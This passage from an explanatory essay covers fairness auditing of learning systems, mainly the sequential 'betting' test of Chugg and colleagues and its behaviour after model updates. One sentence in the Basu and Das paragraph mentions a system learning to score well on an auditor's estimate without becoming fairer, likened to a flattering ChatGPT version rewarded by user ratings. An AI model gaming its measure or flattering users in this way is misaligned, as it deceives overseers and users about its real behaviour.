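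The method therefore suits planned replacements of one frozen model with another, provided the model has little influence on who uses it. A hospital program its manufacturer retrains once a year might qualify. Auditing a model like Cursor's, which changes every few hours, would require a strategic class containing every model its learning rule could produce. The auditor would also need a new sample whenever the users or their behaviour changed.

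In *The Fair Game*, Basu and Das (2025) criticise existing auditing methods because they treat the measure of bias as fixed and don't interact with the system over time. They propose a loop in which an auditor repeatedly estimates bias and a second algorithm uses the estimates to correct the system's predictions. This loop could respond to a change in applicants, but it would also make the auditor's estimate part of the feedback. The system could learn to do well on the estimate without becoming fairer, much as the flattering version of ChatGPT did well on user ratings, so an independent auditor would need a separate measure.

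### Betting against a fair system

An auditor can also keep testing the decisions as the lender makes them. If the auditor runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each new batch, the false alarms accumulate, as approval errors do over a series of updates to a medical algorithm.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by imagining a gambler who bets that the system is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor looks at one decision from each group, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

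1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B),

where Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.5, wealth grows by half if the lender approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B. It falls by half in the opposite case and stays the same if both get the same answer. A negative stake bets that the lender favours group B.

If both applicants have the same chance of approval, the bet is fair and the gambler's average wealth stays at 1. The auditor raises the alarm if wealth ever reaches 20. Suppose this happens to a fair lender with probability p, and the gambler stops betting when it does. Average wealth is then at least 20p, because wealth is never negative. Since the average cannot exceed 1, p is at most 1/20, or 5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the audit runs, so the auditor can check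 the gambler's wealth after every decision and stop at any time.

For example, eight straight wins at a stake of 0.5 bring the gambler's wealth to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, and the auditor raises the alarm. After seven wins it would be only 17.1.

The stake affects how quickly the test detects a gap. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the gambler typically wins 30 of every 100 rounds, loses 20 and draws the rest. At a stake of 0.5, wealth falls to 1.5³⁰ × 0.5²⁰ = 0.18 after 100 such rounds, even though the gap is real. At 0.2, the best fixed stake for this gap, wealth grows to 2.7 and typically reaches 20 after about 300 rounds. The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a learning rule that adjusts the stake based on past results and keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5.

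The 5% limit requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the next applicants from the two groups have the same chance of approval. Applicants don't have to be independent and the model can change, so the test is valid for a lender whose program learns and whose applicants respond to it. If the auditor's data over-represent some applicants, the auditor can correct for this with weights based on known sampling probabilities, as in the calculation of calibrated regret, but detection takes longer.

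This version of the test counts any gap as unfair, including the lender's original 0.10. To allow a tolerance ε, Chugg and colleagues use two gamblers, one for each direction, and subtract ε from the difference each one bets on. Either gambler can trigger the alarm, so each must reach 40 instead of 20 to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. Detection time depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, an increase to 0.15 takes roughly four times as long to detect as an increase to 0.20.

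*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests whether a gap is within a tolerated limit one case at a time, but it takes the cases from a fixed pool and tries to reach a decision with as few queries as possible. An auditor could rerun such a test after each release. But a fixed pool would not reveal a gap that appeared because different people had started to apply.

### A long fair period before an update

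Chugg and colleagues tested their method on a model that was fair for 400 rounds before they replaced it with an unfair one. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit and generally detected the change sooner than the batch tests that corrected for repeated testing. However, the new gap was enormous. They report it as 1.0 in one place and 1.1 in another, although a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. The experiment is therefore little guide to how quickly the test would detect a small gap.

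A long fair period can delay detection because the gambler may lose money during it. Suppose the lender first approves half of each group, and the gambler always stakes 0.2 of its wealth. In 100 typical rounds, 25 wins and 25 losses reduce its wealth from 1 to (1.2 × 0.8)²⁵ = 0.36. After 400 rounds, about 0.017 is left. If an update then raises group A's approval rate to 60%, the gambler typically needs about 700 more rounds to reach 20, instead of the 300 it would need starting from 1. After 4,000 fair rounds, it would need about 4,350 more.

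The learning rule for the stake reduces these losses, because a fair period pushes the stake towards zero. But the longer the history, the less each new result changes the stake, so the gambler can be slow to increase it after an update. Chugg and colleagues prove that the average time to detection is at most on the order of

n + (1/Δ²) · ln(1/(Δ²α)),

where n is the round in which the gap appears, Δ is the smallest gap after that, and α is the false-alarm limit. They conclude that the earlier fair period changes the speed of detection only by a constant factor. But the constant may also apply to n, so the bound as stated still allows a delay that grows with the length of the fair period. The gap must also stay open. If it closes again after a month, the test may never raise the alarm.

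If the auditor knows when an update will happen, the gambler can hold back half of its money until then. Holding money back is the same as betting zero, so the 5% limit still applies. In the example, the gambler would have at least 0.5 at the update and would then need about 370 rounds to reach 20, however long the fair period had been.

Change-detection methods work without the date of the update. One approach tops the gambler's wealth up to 1 whenever it falls below that level, so a long fair period can no longer exhaust it. This gives up the 5% limit, because a gambler with endless new money will eventually raise a false alarm, but the auditor can still control how often that happens. The gambler receives at most 1 per round, and fair bets cannot increase wealth on average, so if the lender is fair, reaching a threshold of 10,000 takes at least 10,000 rounds on average. With that threshold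 and a stake of 0.2, the gambler would typically detect the lender's new gap within about 920 rounds. This is slower than holding money back for a known date, but it also works for a program that learns continuously and has no release dates.
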